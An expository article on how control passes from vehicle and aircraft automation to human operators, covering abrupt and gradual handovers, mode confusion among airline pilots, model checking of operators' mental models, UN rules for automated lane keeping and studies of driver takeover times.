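# Gradual and Abrupt Handovers from Automation to Human Operators, and the Mode Confusion That Follows

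## How control passes from a machine to its operator

In a handover, control of a task passes from an automatic system to a person. An airliner's autopilot disconnects and the pilot flies by hand. A controller in a chemical plant switches to manual mode and an operator starts setting the valve. A car stops steering itself and the driver has to steer. A person chooses when to give control to the system, but control often returns at a moment nobody chose, and often just when the task has become harder.

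Handovers exist because most automation works only under some conditions. Engineers of driving systems call these conditions the operational design domain, which covers things such as roads, speeds, weather and times of day. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), the standard that gives the car industry its vocabulary, lists good lane markings as another example. A machine may well outperform a person inside its domain, but its performance can collapse outside it, which engineers call brittleness. People's performance mostly declines less sharply. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) cites the psychologist Paul Fitts, who noted in 1951 that telephone switchboard operators still connected most calls at the busiest times, while overloaded automatic exchanges had broken down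 completely.

One way to avoid handovers is to build a machine that needs no human to fall back on. Some cars already work like this within a limited area, and bring themselves to a safe stop when something goes wrong. Abbink, who argues one side of the debate in the 2022 paper, replies that a system that can work is a long way from one that works always and everywhere. An aircraft took off, flew and landed under automatic control in 1947, yet airliners still carry two pilots. Until automation is that reliable, somebody has to be able to take over, and the takeover is itself a weak point. The University of Michigan's *It’s the Transitions…!* (2019), a short project description and not a study, states that breakdowns in aviation and similar fields occur mainly at transitions and in unusual conditions. It lists a transfer of control without adequate warning as one of the triggers.

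### Trading control and sharing it

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, distinguished between trading control, in which human and computer do the same task at different times, and sharing control, in which they do it at the same time. A driving instructor trades control by saying "I have control" and taking the wheel from a learner, and shares it by pushing the wheel a little while the learner's hands stay on it. Researchers still use this distinction, which was drawn for remotely operated undersea machines but applies unchanged to cars and aircraft.

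The distinction between traded and shared control applies to individual tasks rather than to a whole vehicle, because one car can have both. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, trades control of speed with the driver. It controls the speed until the driver brakes or switches it off. The same car may have a steering wheel that nudges the driver towards the middle of the lane, in which case the system and the driver share control of steering.

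An operator and a machine can share control in two main ways. In haptic shared control, the machine applies forces that the operator feels. In a car, a motor adds torque to the steering wheel, which keeps its normal connection to the front tyres, and the driver can go along with the push or overpower it. In input mixing, the steering wheel doesn't control the tyres directly. A computer combines the driver's command with its own and sends the result to the vehicle, so the position of the wheel may not match what the tyres do. Both forms raise the question of control authority, meaning how much each party's input influences what the vehicle does.

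De Winter and colleagues reserve the term "shared control" for tasks that either the human or the machine could, in the right conditions, do alone, though writers often apply it to any imperfect machine with a person in attendance. A collision warning doesn't qualify because it only advises the driver, who still does all the steering and braking. The computer that keeps an unstable military aircraft in the air doesn't qualify either, because no pilot could do that job by hand. Under this stricter definition, the research leans heavily toward traded control. The same paper cites one review of 129 experiments on how fast drivers take over from a traded-control system and another of 189 studies of takeover warnings. Only a few experiments have compared trading with sharing.

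### What the driver has to be ready for

How hard a handover is depends a good deal on what the person was doing beforehand. For cars, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a revised edition, keeps the organization's six levels, from no automation (Level 0) to full automation (Level 5). A level describes the role that the design gives the driver, regardless of what the driver does, so someone who dozes off while using a system that needs watching still has the job of watching it.

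At SAE Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise constantly and be ready to correct it without waiting for an alert. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which governs the approval of such systems, the driver always remains responsible for control. A Level 2 handover therefore transfers work but not responsibility. At Level 3, the car does the whole driving task within its domain, and the driver may look away but must respond when the car asks for help. SAE International illustrates the difference with a fire alarm, which a person can hear and react to properly without having monitored it.

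A takeover request is the signal that tells the operator to resume control. SAE calls it a "request to intervene" and reserves that phrase for Level 3 and above. The time budget is the time between the request and the moment when the operator must be in control. SAE expects a Level 3 system to keep driving for at least several seconds after its request. Designers more often discuss budgets of 10 to 30 seconds, according to de Winter and colleagues. Their example is Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system of 2021, which worked at up to 60 km/h on certain stretches of motorway and gave ten seconds' notice. The car must be able to drive the whole distance it covers during the budget, which for ten seconds is about 170 metres at 60 km/h and 300 metres at 108 km/h.

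Below Level 3, the driver may have no time to prepare for a handover. In one of SAE International's examples, a camera fault stops a lane-keeping system from reliably detecting lane markings. The system displays a message on the console and disengages at the same moment, so the driver has to steer immediately.

### How fast authority changes, and whether the operator is told

That lane-keeping system shows abrupt disengagement, in which the automation gives up all its authority over a task at once. The alternative is graceful degradation, in which a system loses capability or authority gradually or in steps but keeps some function meanwhile. Engineers treat it as a goal for machines, and in 1975 Norman and Bobrow applied the same phrase to people, whose performance under overload tends to decline gradually rather than collapse. A step can be the loss of a whole function. When a Level 2 car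 stops steering but still controls its speed, UNECE treats it as having dropped to Level 1. This partial disengagement has its own problems.

A handover can be gradual or abrupt, and the operator may or may not be told about it, which gives four combinations. For example, a Level 3 car that gives ten seconds' notice and then stops steering all at once has made an abrupt handover with plenty of warning. People often confuse the two distinctions and assume that operators always know about a gradual handover and are always surprised by an abrupt one.

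| | Announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Abrupt** | A signal comes before the release or with it; authority falls to zero at one moment. | Authority falls to zero at one moment, and no signal comes. |
| **Gradual** | A signal marks the start of the withdrawal; authority shrinks over some seconds or in steps. | Authority shrinks over some seconds or in steps, and no signal comes. |

"Announced" here means signalled by a light, sound, message or vibration whose purpose is to inform. This definition excludes the weakening pull of a steering motor. Not everyone would accept that exclusion, since Abbink regards the force on the wheel as a channel of communication, and a better one than a chime.

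Some cases do not fit neatly into either column. Under UNECE's definitions, a Level 2 system in its "on" mode may be active or in stand-by, where it produces no control output. If the only difference on the dashboard is the colour of a small symbol, a driver looking elsewhere will not see the change. A driver who knows only that the system is on does not know whether it is steering, and this can lead to mode confusion, a mistaken belief about what the automation is doing. The rules are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs, a register of vehicle regulations, lists a proposal before a United Nations working group in May 2026 to specify how these systems detect their boundaries and switch from one feature to another.

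### One stretch of faded markings, four handovers

Suppose a car is steering itself along a straight motorway at 108 km/h (30 metres a second). At second 0, the lane markings begin to fade. At second 6, a gust pushes the car to the left. At second 10, the camera can no longer detect the markings, and at second 12 the road enters a gentle right-hand bend with a radius of 1,000 metres. The driver can still tell where the lane is from the barrier and the traffic ahead. These figures are illustrative, and the example covers only steering.

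The bend limits how long the driver has to take over. If nobody turns the wheel, the car goes straight while the lane curves away, and after *t* seconds it is off centre by roughly (30*t*)² / (2 × 1,000) metres, or 0.45*t*². A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. It drifts that far in about 1.4 seconds, so by second 13.4 its left tyres are in the next lane.

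In this example of an abrupt, announced handover, the car is at Level 3 and the driver is reading. At second 0 a chime sounds and the display shows a takeover request with a time budget of ten seconds. The car keeps steering with full authority. The driver looks up at second 2 and has both hands on the wheel by second 5. At second 6 the gust arrives and the car turns the wheel to correct for it. At second 8 the driver presses a button, the motor stops applying torque, and the driver steers alone, with four seconds left before the bend. At Level 2, the same kind of handover can leave much less time. If the car announces the handover and releases the steering at second 10, the driver has two seconds until the bend and 3.4 until the car leaves its lane, though a Level 2 driver should have been watching the road throughout.

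In an abrupt, silent handover, nothing changes on the display, and the car deals with the gust at second 6 as before. At second 10 the motor stops steering. A driver with a firm grip may notice that the wheel has gone slack, but a driver whose hands are resting on it lightly probably won't, because the road is straight and the car stays in its lane without any steering. Nobody is steering from second 10, but the first clear sign of this comes at second 12, when the lane bends to the right and the wheel stays still.

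In the gradual, announced handover, the car has haptic shared control and the driver's hands are on the wheel from the start. At second 0 a tone sounds and the display shows that steering support is decreasing. The motor's authority then falls by a tenth of its initial level every second. When the gust comes at second 6, the motor supplies only two fifths of the correction it would have made before the handover, and the driver, feeling the car move left, has to add the rest. By second 10 the motor contributes nothing, and the driver, who has already been steering in earnest for several seconds, takes the bend alone. This arrangement depends on the driver holding the wheel, because without hands on the wheel the car would drift further in the gust than it did for the driver who was reading in the Level 3 car.

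In the gradual and silent case, the motor weakens on the same schedule but without a tone or message, so the driver can notice the change only by feel. In the 2022 debate, de Winter, arguing against Abbink, points out that steering forces can drop below what a person perceives when the grip is loose or the car is already close to its intended path. Both are likely on a straight road. The gust at second 6 gives the driver one good chance to notice that the motor has weakened. Without the gust, the driver would reach second 12 knowing as little as the driver in the abrupt and silent case.

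In all four versions, the car releases control. The camera might instead misidentify a seam of tar as the lane edge, and the car would then follow the seam with full authority and no alert. In a silent failure like this, the handover begins only when the driver starts it.

### Three positions

Researchers disagree about which handover to build. In the 2022 debate, de Winter argues that the machine should do the whole task for as long as it can, then hand over in one announced step, with enough time for the operator to get ready. Abbink argues that while the operator remains responsible, the two should share control throughout, so that the machine can withdraw gradually while the operator is already steering. A third position, compatible with either approach, is that the system should announce its falling confidence early, before it transfers any authority.

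## How operators lose track of what the automation is doing

All three positions depend on the operator knowing what the machine is doing, but operators often don't. Most of the early evidence comes from airline pilots, because airliners had many kinds of automatic control and switched between them on their own long before cars did.

### Modes, mode errors and surprises

A mode is a state in which a machine follows a particular set of rules, so the same button can do different things in different modes. In *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, Andre and Degani (1997) describe someone watching a film on a video recorder when the phone rings. The viewer presses "mute" on a universal remote control, but nothing happens because the remote is in recorder mode and "mute" works only in television mode. The remote has no display, so the viewer has to remember which mode button they pressed last.

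The psychologist Donald Norman called this a mode error, in which a person carries out an intention in a way that suits one mode while the device is in another. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, point out that this error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds to the same input differently in different modes. They therefore class it as a breakdown between human and machine rather than simply as human error.

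Early research on mode error dealt with word processors and similar devices, which do nothing until somebody presses a key. An autopilot keeps flying the aircraft, and can change modes, while the pilot touches nothing. Sarter and Woods (1995), in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, extended the idea of mode error to such machines. Their operators need mode awareness, the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next. A pilot who can read the name of the active mode but does not expect it to change at the next altitude has only partial mode awareness.

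Operators who lose mode awareness may experience an automation surprise, in which the automation does something they did not expect or fails to do something they expected. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, report that crews generally discover their misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays, for example when the aircraft flies straight through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then they may have little time to recover.

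### Changes that nobody commanded

A pilot who presses a button to change modes knows when and why the mode is changing, and can check the result. The pilot doesn't have this help when the system changes modes by itself. Sarter and Woods studied the Boeing 737-300, whose flight management system is a set of computers that can follow a planned route and control the aircraft's speed and height. In vertical speed mode, the pilot chooses a rate of climb and the system holds it. If the rate is too steep, the aircraft slows down, and the system switches to level change mode to keep the speed safe. The rate of climb can then change dramatically even though nobody has touched the controls.

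To keep up with such a change, the pilot has to know the rule behind it, recognise that its conditions are nearly met, and look at the right part of the display at the right moment. The display shows the new mode as a short label on the instrument that shows the aircraft's attitude. One pilot told Woods and Sarter that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it". In the terms used earlier for handovers, the change is announced but easy to miss.

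Automation that acts by itself also makes errors of omission more likely. A pilot using an autopilot can do harm by failing to step in, as can the driver in the motorway example, who doesn't notice that the steering motor has stopped and so doesn't steer into the bend. By contrast, a word processor user who has lost track of the mode does no harm until he or she types something, which would be an error of commission.

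An omission can go unnoticed for a long time. One crew told Sarter and Woods that air traffic control had them level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. They did not correct the cruise altitude in the computer, and nothing seemed wrong until they reached the point where they should have begun descending. The aircraft stayed level, and its airspeed fell from 280 to 190 knots while the pilots worked out why. When they finally started the descent, the computer set a rate of 6,000 feet per minute to return to the planned path, and the aircraft accelerated to its maximum permitted speed.

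### What airline pilots failed to predict

That incident comes from Sarter and Woods's survey of Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, which 135 of 887 pilots answered. About two thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that the flight management system had modes and features they didn't understand. When asked for specific cases, the respondents gave 28 reports of mode changes they had not commanded. Pilots who had had problems with the automation may have been more likely to reply, so the percentages are only a rough guide. Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the aircraft. The crews picked up routine procedures quickly, but in their last training sessions they still struggled with much of what had puzzled the experienced pilots, including uncommanded mode changes.

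Sarter and Woods then built these trouble spots into a simulated flight of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Of the 20 pilots who flew it, 14 had experience on the aircraft and six were finishing their training for it. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control, while an observer took notes and introduced failures. In quiet moments, the pilots also answered questions about what the system would do next.

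In answer to one question, 20 pilots described how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots. During take-off, the autothrottle sets the engine power. Below 64 knots, it pushes the power levers forward again if the pilot pulls them back, so a pilot who wants to stop has to disconnect it first. Sixteen pilots left out that step, though three of them realised their mistake when asked directly about the autothrottle. Of the four who included it, one thought it was just standard procedure and did not know the reason for it.

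| What the pilots had to predict, explain or do | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the two main mode labels that appear during take-off | 5 of 20 expected both; 3 could name neither |
| Say at what height the go-around mode, for abandoning a landing, becomes available | 5 of 20 knew |
| Explain how to leave the automatic approach mode late in the descent | 3 of 20 knew all three ways; 7 knew none |
| Say what the system does if the chosen climb is too steep | 9 of 20 knew, all of them experienced on the aircraft |
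| Engage a mode after entering a new target | 7 of 20 forgot at least once |

The last row of the table shows the simplest omission. The pilots entered a new speed or height but did not switch on a mode that would bring the aircraft to it, and they were surprised when the aircraft didn't respond.

During the final descent, the observer cut off the glideslope signal, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The only sign on the main display was that some symbols disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. Sarter and Woods did not time these delays precisely. They conclude that removing a symbol is a poor way to tell people something has gone wrong.

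Sarter and Woods chose situations they already knew were difficult, so these results don't show how often pilots make mistakes on an ordinary flight. On routine tasks, fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any trouble. The take-off result is also based on what pilots said, not what they did. Two of them said they would hold the levers back by hand, which might have worked. The study does show that experienced pilots can be unaware of gaps in their knowledge. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

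Sarter and Woods also question the usual focus on the moment when a pilot takes over completely. The pilots they studied had the most difficulty when moving between levels of automation, because each change altered which targets the system was following. A handover that passes through several such levels gives the operator more changes to track than one that goes straight to manual control. This doesn't show that gradual handovers are worse in general, because a steering motor that gets weaker has no new rules for the driver to learn.

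Later studies suggest that the problem persisted. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) ran full simulated flights on the Airbus A320, a more highly automated aircraft, and still found mode errors and surprises. There were also more situations in which a pilot could step in late or not at all, possibly because the system did more by itself.

Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked airline pilots to explain events in which properly working automation had behaved unexpectedly, and analysed 178 questionnaires. In the easiest case, an aircraft met the radio beam that marks the line of the runway at too wide an angle and flew through it, which might also have happened with a pilot flying by hand. For this event, 83% of the pilots gave only acceptable explanations. Just 21% did so when an aircraft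 missed its height restrictions during a computer-planned descent, where the crew cannot see the relevant calculations. Neither flying hours nor experience with automation predicted who did well. The pilots explained the events on paper, so the study tested their understanding but not whether they would have noticed the problems in time.

### How a small misunderstanding grows into an accident

Woods and Sarter argue that automation is most likely to surprise an operator when it acts without an immediate instruction, the operator does not fully understand it, and the displays give weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Most surprises end harmlessly, and whether one leads to an accident depends on what else is happening at the time.

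Woods and Sarter use the term "going sour" for accidents that begin with something minor and recoverable. The crew misreads the situation and acts on the misreading, or fails to act, and the automation keeps following instructions that no longer fit the situation. Each step makes the next one harder to correct. Woods and Sarter also describe an escalation principle, that a crew has to monitor, communicate and think more as the trouble grows. If the automation is hard to query or redirect, the extra work falls on the pilots when they have the least time for it.

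The crash of an Airbus A320 near Bangalore in 1990 fits this description. As Sarter and Woods reconstruct it, the aircraft was within 200 feet of a target altitude when the pilot selected a lower one. Usually this would only have changed the target, but because the aircraft was so close to the old one, it also activated open descent, a mode in which the engines idle and the aircraft maintains its speed by pointing its nose down. This mode also does not apply any height limits the crew has programmed. The pilot probably had no reason to expect a mode change and so did not look for one. The crew discovered the change ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

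Woods and Sarter argue that going-sour accidents require several causes to combine, among them training, fatigue, poor teamwork and a late or rough transfer of control, and that removing any one of them might have prevented the accident. They therefore reject two common verdicts, that the pilots misused a sound aircraft or that the aircraft had too much automation. Their explanation is plausible, but its reliance on a combination of causes makes it hard to test. One of their signs of a going-sour accident is that investigators say afterwards that all the necessary information was available, and this can't be used to predict an accident or count near misses. Woods and Sarter leave open whether such accidents are a growing share of the risk in aviation.

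### Comparing the machine with the operator's idea of it

*An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) describes a way to look for mode confusion without using pilots. The method assumes that operators decide what to do using a mental model of the automation, and that they are surprised when the real system departs from it. An analyst can draw both the system and the mental model as state diagrams, which show the possible states and the events that lead from one to another. A computer then runs both diagrams through every possible sequence of events and reports where they diverge. This exhaustive search is called model checking.

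In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) tried model checking on "kill the capture", a known surprise in which the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner abandons its attempt to level off at the chosen altitude. The mental model in such an analysis can come from human-factors experts or training manuals, or it can simply express the requirement that the system behave consistently. In *Analyzing Mode Confusion via Model Checking*, Lüttgen and Carreno examined whether model checking suits this task better than theorem proving, in which a computer helps construct a mathematical proof about the system.

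Andre and Degani describe how Degani lost track of a simple automated system, a car's cruise control. He was driving at 40 mph in slow traffic on a rainy night and set the cruise control to hold that speed. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 mph for about ten miles. By then he had forgotten that the cruise control was on, and no dashboard light reminded him. On the exit ramp he took his foot off the accelerator, expecting the car to slow down for a bend. Just below 40 mph the cruise control cut in, and he lost control as the car sped into the junction, which was luckily empty.

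A simplified version of that cruise control has five states. In "off" and "on", the driver controls the speed and the system has no speed stored. In "holding", the system maintains the set speed. In "overridden", the driver is pressing the accelerator to go faster than the set speed, but the system is ready to take over again. In "cancelled", the set speed is still stored, but the system doesn't return to it until the driver presses "resume".

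Suppose a driver wrongly believes that the accelerator cancels the cruise control, as the brake does. The driver's mental model then has only four states, because it lacks the "overridden" state.

| Current state | Event | Next state of the system | Next state in the driver's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Driver switches on | On | On |
| On | Driver presses "set" at 40 mph | Holding | Holding |
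| Holding | Driver brakes | Cancelled | Cancelled |
| Holding | Driver presses accelerator | Overridden | Cancelled |
| Overridden | Car slows to 40 mph | Holding | No such state |
| Overridden | Driver brakes | Cancelled | No such state |
| Cancelled | Driver presses "resume" | Holding | Holding |

The search starts with both diagrams at "off". After the driver switches on and presses "set", both are at "holding". When the driver presses the accelerator, the system moves to "overridden" but the mental model moves to "cancelled". The driver can't notice the difference yet, because the driver controls the speed in both states. When the driver releases the accelerator and the car slows to 40 mph, the system returns to "holding". The mental model stays at "cancelled", so the driver expects the car to keep slowing down. The shortest route to a surprise therefore has four events: switch on, set,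 accelerate, slow to 40. If the driver had braked before the car slowed to 40 mph, both diagrams would have ended at "cancelled" and the driver would not have discovered the mistake.

Andre and Degani's analysis also covers forgetting, which was Degani's own problem. They imagine a driver who understands the system perfectly but doesn't remember what happened last. Even this driver can't tell whether the car will slow past 40 mph, as it does in the "on" state, or hold 40, as it does in "overridden", because the switches look the same in both. A display of the stored speed would distinguish the two states if the driver looked at it.

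The method can show that a confusion is possible, but not that real drivers experience it. An analyst has to supply the mental model, and the search will miss any misunderstanding the analyst didn't include. Rushby (2016) acknowledges in his lecture slides, *Marktoberdorf NATO Summer School 2016, Lecture 4*, that researchers still debate what mental models are like, and he assumes that they can take the form of state diagrams. A single diagram also may not represent a whole profession, since the pilots Mauro and colleagues questioned differed widely in how well they understood the same event.

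The search also does not show how likely a sequence is, or whether a tired driver would notice in time. Rushby offers it as a tool for human-factors researchers, not a replacement for them. It also suits abrupt changes better than gradual ones. A steering motor that fades over ten seconds does not pass through a few distinct states, so an analyst would have to divide the fade into artificial steps.

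### Measuring what operators know

Researchers can't observe mode awareness directly, so they infer it from what operators say, where they look or what they do. The simplest approach is to ask operators to rate their own awareness, but people who are confused about the mode usually don't know it. In a more demanding test, researchers stop a simulation at a random moment, blank the displays and ask the operator what was happening. Sarter and Woods object that asking the question draws the pilot's attention to what matters. Someone who can name the active mode when asked may not have been thinking about it a moment earlier. The same objection applies to the questions in their own simulator study, which may have made the pilots look more aware than they were.

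Eye-tracking avoids the interruption and shows whether a driver or pilot looked at the mode display, but not whether they took in what was there. For example, some pilots stared at a display without noticing that the glideslope symbols were missing.

Sarter and Woods prefer to test awareness by building events into a task and watching whether operators respond to them as an aware operator would. They admit that this assumes awareness and performance are closely linked, and suggest interviewing operators afterwards to find out why they acted as they did.

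Researchers on automated driving often treat behaviour that suits the current mode as a sign of mode awareness, and behaviour that doesn't as a sign of confusion. Plum and Shi (2025) question this inference in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*. They give the example of a driver who answers a text message while using a Level 2 system, which requires constant supervision. The driver may be confused and believe that the car is in a mode that allows texting, or may know that it isn't and misuse the system because the message seems more important.

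A confused driver may also behave correctly by luck, or because the design of the controls prompts the right action, so correct behavior does not rule out confusion. Plum and Shi also separate knowing what each mode does from knowing which one is active, a distinction they take from Kurpiers and colleagues. A driver can have either kind of knowledge without the other, and an observer cannot tell from a single act, such as texting, which is missing.

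Counting every driver who texts as confused about the mode could distort a result. Suppose 100 drivers are using a Level 2 system, and 20 of them wrongly think they may look away. Fifteen of those 20 text, and so do 20 of the 80 who know the rules. A researcher using this method would report 35 confused drivers instead of 20. Of those 35, 20 would know which mode they were in, and the count would miss the five confused drivers who did not text.

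Plum and Shi give no data on how often this happens, so they show that behavioural measures can mislead, not that any particular study is wrong. They recommend combining several measures, which helps most when the measures have different weaknesses. Asking the texting driver which mode is active and what it requires would distinguish confusion from misuse, although the driver might not admit to knowing the rules. The same ambiguity affects experiments on handovers. A driver who grabs the wheel within two seconds of a chime may have learned only that the chime means "steer", so reaction times alone won't show whether the driver knows what the car has stopped doing.

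## The case for handing over control in one announced step

Traded control gives operators who struggle to follow an automated system less to keep track of, because only one party does each task at a time. In the debate published by de Winter and colleagues, de Winter adds that keeping the driver constantly involved mostly preserves the driver's mistakes.

### One driver at a time

De Winter builds on the work of the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who helped define trading and sharing in 1978. In *Human Centred Automation: Oxymoron or Common Sense?* (1995), Sheridan argued that keeping a human in the control loop is not always a good idea, because people can respond slowly and unreliably. For this reason, operators of high-speed trains and nuclear power plants have to keep their hands off the controls in critical situations. Sheridan also asked whether making a system more human-centred makes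 it less automatic to exactly the same degree.

For steering, the argument is that haptic shared control still needs the driver to steer sensibly. A driver who freezes or turns the wrong way can cause a crash that the automation alone would have avoided. An experiment on emergency steering found such collisions even when the automation worked as intended.

De Winter also argues that drivers gain little in return. On a narrow simulated road, they strayed on average 8.7 centimetres from the lane centre when steering by hand and 7.4 with haptic help. On a wider road, the average fell from 23 centimetres to 14 or 16, depending on the type of help. In one of de Winter's own experiments, a haptic accelerator pedal made drivers slightly worse at keeping a steady gap to the car ahead. Automation already outperforms people at both tasks, so a designer who only wanted better lane-keeping would have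 no reason to involve the driver. Abbink, however, mainly wants drivers to stay involved so that they can catch the machine's errors, which these averages from routine driving don't measure.

With haptic shared control, the driver and the car can also disagree about where to steer. If the car starts to overtake a lorry but the driver wants to stay in the lane, the motor and the driver push the wheel in opposite directions until one gives way. Software can try to predict what the driver intends, but de Winter points out that it will sometimes be wrong. A driver who finds the pushing annoying may switch the system off and lose its benefits. In a survey cited by de Winter and colleagues, drivers had less trust in lane-keeping assistance that pushes on the wheel than in adaptive cruise control, partly because of discomfort.

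A one-step handover also gives the driver only one mode change to notice. With haptic shared control, forces alone aren't enough to show the driver that the system is on. De Winter gives the example of Volvo's Pilot Assist, which also needs status lights and hands-on-wheel warnings. But traded control has this advantage only if designers keep it simple. A car with separate traded systems for speed, lane-keeping and traffic lights has many combinations of "on" and "off", and drivers have trouble telling which systems are active.

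De Winter adds that shared control has some of the problems it is meant to solve. In one simulator study, people drove at an average of 113.3 km/h with haptic steering and 105.7 km/h without it, which offset some of the added safety. In the same study, weakening the steering forces above a certain speed prevented this. He also suspects that constant guidance may cause drivers to lose skill, as sometimes happens when a machine guides the limbs of people learning a movement. Nobody has compared the long-term effects of the two kinds of control on drivers, so de Winter's suggestion that shared control could be worse is as speculative as the opposite claim.

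De Winter's main real-world example is automatic emergency braking, which takes over completely and is required by regulators. Abbink objects that it acts only at the last moment, when the car may be 0.8 seconds from a collision, so drivers don't come to depend on it. De Winter accuses Abbink of excluding a success because it doesn't suit his argument. The example shows that a machine can do better by acting alone, but it is weaker evidence about handovers, because emergency braking doesn't drive for half an hour and then return control to a driver who has been reading.

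De Winter argues more broadly that human error is the main cause of the 1.35 million deaths on the world's roads each year. Petermeijer, the third participant in the debate, calls this a fallacy. Because the law makes drivers responsible for controlling the car, a car that works as designed can't be blamed, even if its design contributed to a crash. The death toll shows that manual driving is dangerous, but it doesn't show how many of those deaths traded control would prevent.

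### From the first warning to a safe stop

Traded control depends on a handover that an unprepared person can manage. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) describes such a handover in detail. The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed for long periods without further input from the driver. These systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

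The regulation took effect in January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record, which lists amendments up to January 2026. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safe stopping place. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page updated since, summarises four supplements adopted by June 2025, and the summaries mention no change to the handover timings. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a fifth, which went forward for a vote in June 2026 and would exempt systems already approved under a separate regulation on automated driving.

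Suppose a driver is watching a film on the car's screen at 130 km/h and will need to take over at a motorway exit. The handover then goes through six steps.

An exit is a planned event because it is known in advance. The car must issue the takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, early enough to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. A car that holds 130 km/h during a ten-second wait travels about 360 metres, and braking at 4 m/s² takes another 160, so it must issue the request at least 520 metres before the exit. For unplanned events, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem.

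The driver can also trigger a takeover request by unbuckling the seat belt or leaving the seat for more than a second. The car also checks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it detects fewer than two of these signs within the past 30 seconds, it gives a distinctive warning, and if nothing changes, it issues a takeover request within 15 seconds.

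When the car issues the request, it must show a visual signal that includes a picture of hands on a steering wheel, and add a sound, a vibration or both. The film stops automatically, which removes the distraction and serves as a further signal.

The car keeps driving while the time budget runs. It can slow down but is normally not allowed to stop. The warning must escalate within four seconds and from then on must include something the driver can feel.

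**The car checks the driver's input.** Before a driver can take over by grasping the wheel, the car must confirm that they are attentive, either from a gaze directed at the road or mirrors or from head movement. The driver can also take over by steering with enough force for long enough, or by using the off switch. The switch must be hard to press by accident, and the design must ensure that the driver has control of the steering when the system turns off. If a driver stamps on the brake without holding the wheel, perhaps because they are startled, the car slows and issues a takeover request but keeps steering.

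When the car releases control, its steering and speed control end together, and the display shows that the system is off. The car may not automatically switch to another function that continuously steers or controls speed, so the driver doesn't go from a Level 3 system to a Level 2 system with different duties. Emergency braking stays on. The regulation allows one exception to this abrupt release: the car may offer corrective steering that gradually fades afterward, to get the driver used to steering again.

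If the driver doesn't respond to the takeover request, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It switches on its hazard lights and heads for the safest stopping place it can reach, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². Braking at that rate from 130 km/h takes about nine seconds, so the car stops at least 19 seconds after the request. The driver can still take over while it slows. Once stopped, the car can't move off without manual input, and the system stays unavailable until the driver restarts the engine.

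The car cannot always give the driver the full ten seconds' notice. After a severe failure, it may begin the stopping manoeuvre immediately. More often, the problem is an obstacle. A car approved for 130 km/h must be able to detect objects at least 150 metres ahead, but it covers that distance in about four seconds, too little time to give ten seconds' notice of a stationary vehicle first detected at that range. The handover therefore works only if the car can handle such an emergency without the driver, and United Nations rules require it to be able to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle or in a blocked lane. If a collision is imminent, the car may also delay releasing control until the danger has passed.

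### How quickly drivers respond, and how well they then drive

Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to start driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on handovers published between 2010 and 2025. It defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. It doesn't count returning a hand to the wheel, because the time this takes varies little between situations and may reflect a reflex more than a decision.

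In a 2019 analysis of 129 experiments covering 520 takeover cases, Zhang and colleagues found that mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated a lower average, 1.14 seconds, from four car manufacturers' reports on 1,143 takeovers in real vehicles. If those drivers were already watching the road, as test drivers are supposed to, their average is little guide to how quickly someone watching a film would take over.

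Three of the experiments in the 2026 review show how much the situation matters:

| Experiment | Situation | Mean takeover time (s) | Standard deviation (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | Young drivers, no other task, light traffic | 2.58 | 0.97 |
| Traffic density | Young drivers, no other task, heavy traffic | 3.52 | 1.17 |
| Age | Young drivers, reading | 3.61 | 1.79 |
| Age | Older drivers, reading | 4.33 | 1.84 |
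| Type of signal | Watching a video, visual signal only | 2.42 | 1.09 |
| Type of signal | Watching a video, visual signal and vibration | 1.88 | 0.80 |

All these averages are well below ten seconds, but a time budget has to suit slow drivers too. An older driver who was reading and took three standard deviations longer than the mean would need 9.85 seconds, only just within the budget. If takeover times followed a bell curve, about one driver in 700 would be slower than that. The proportion is probably higher, because takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. The age difference is also uncertain, since the traffic experiment compared the same two age groups and found no significant difference.

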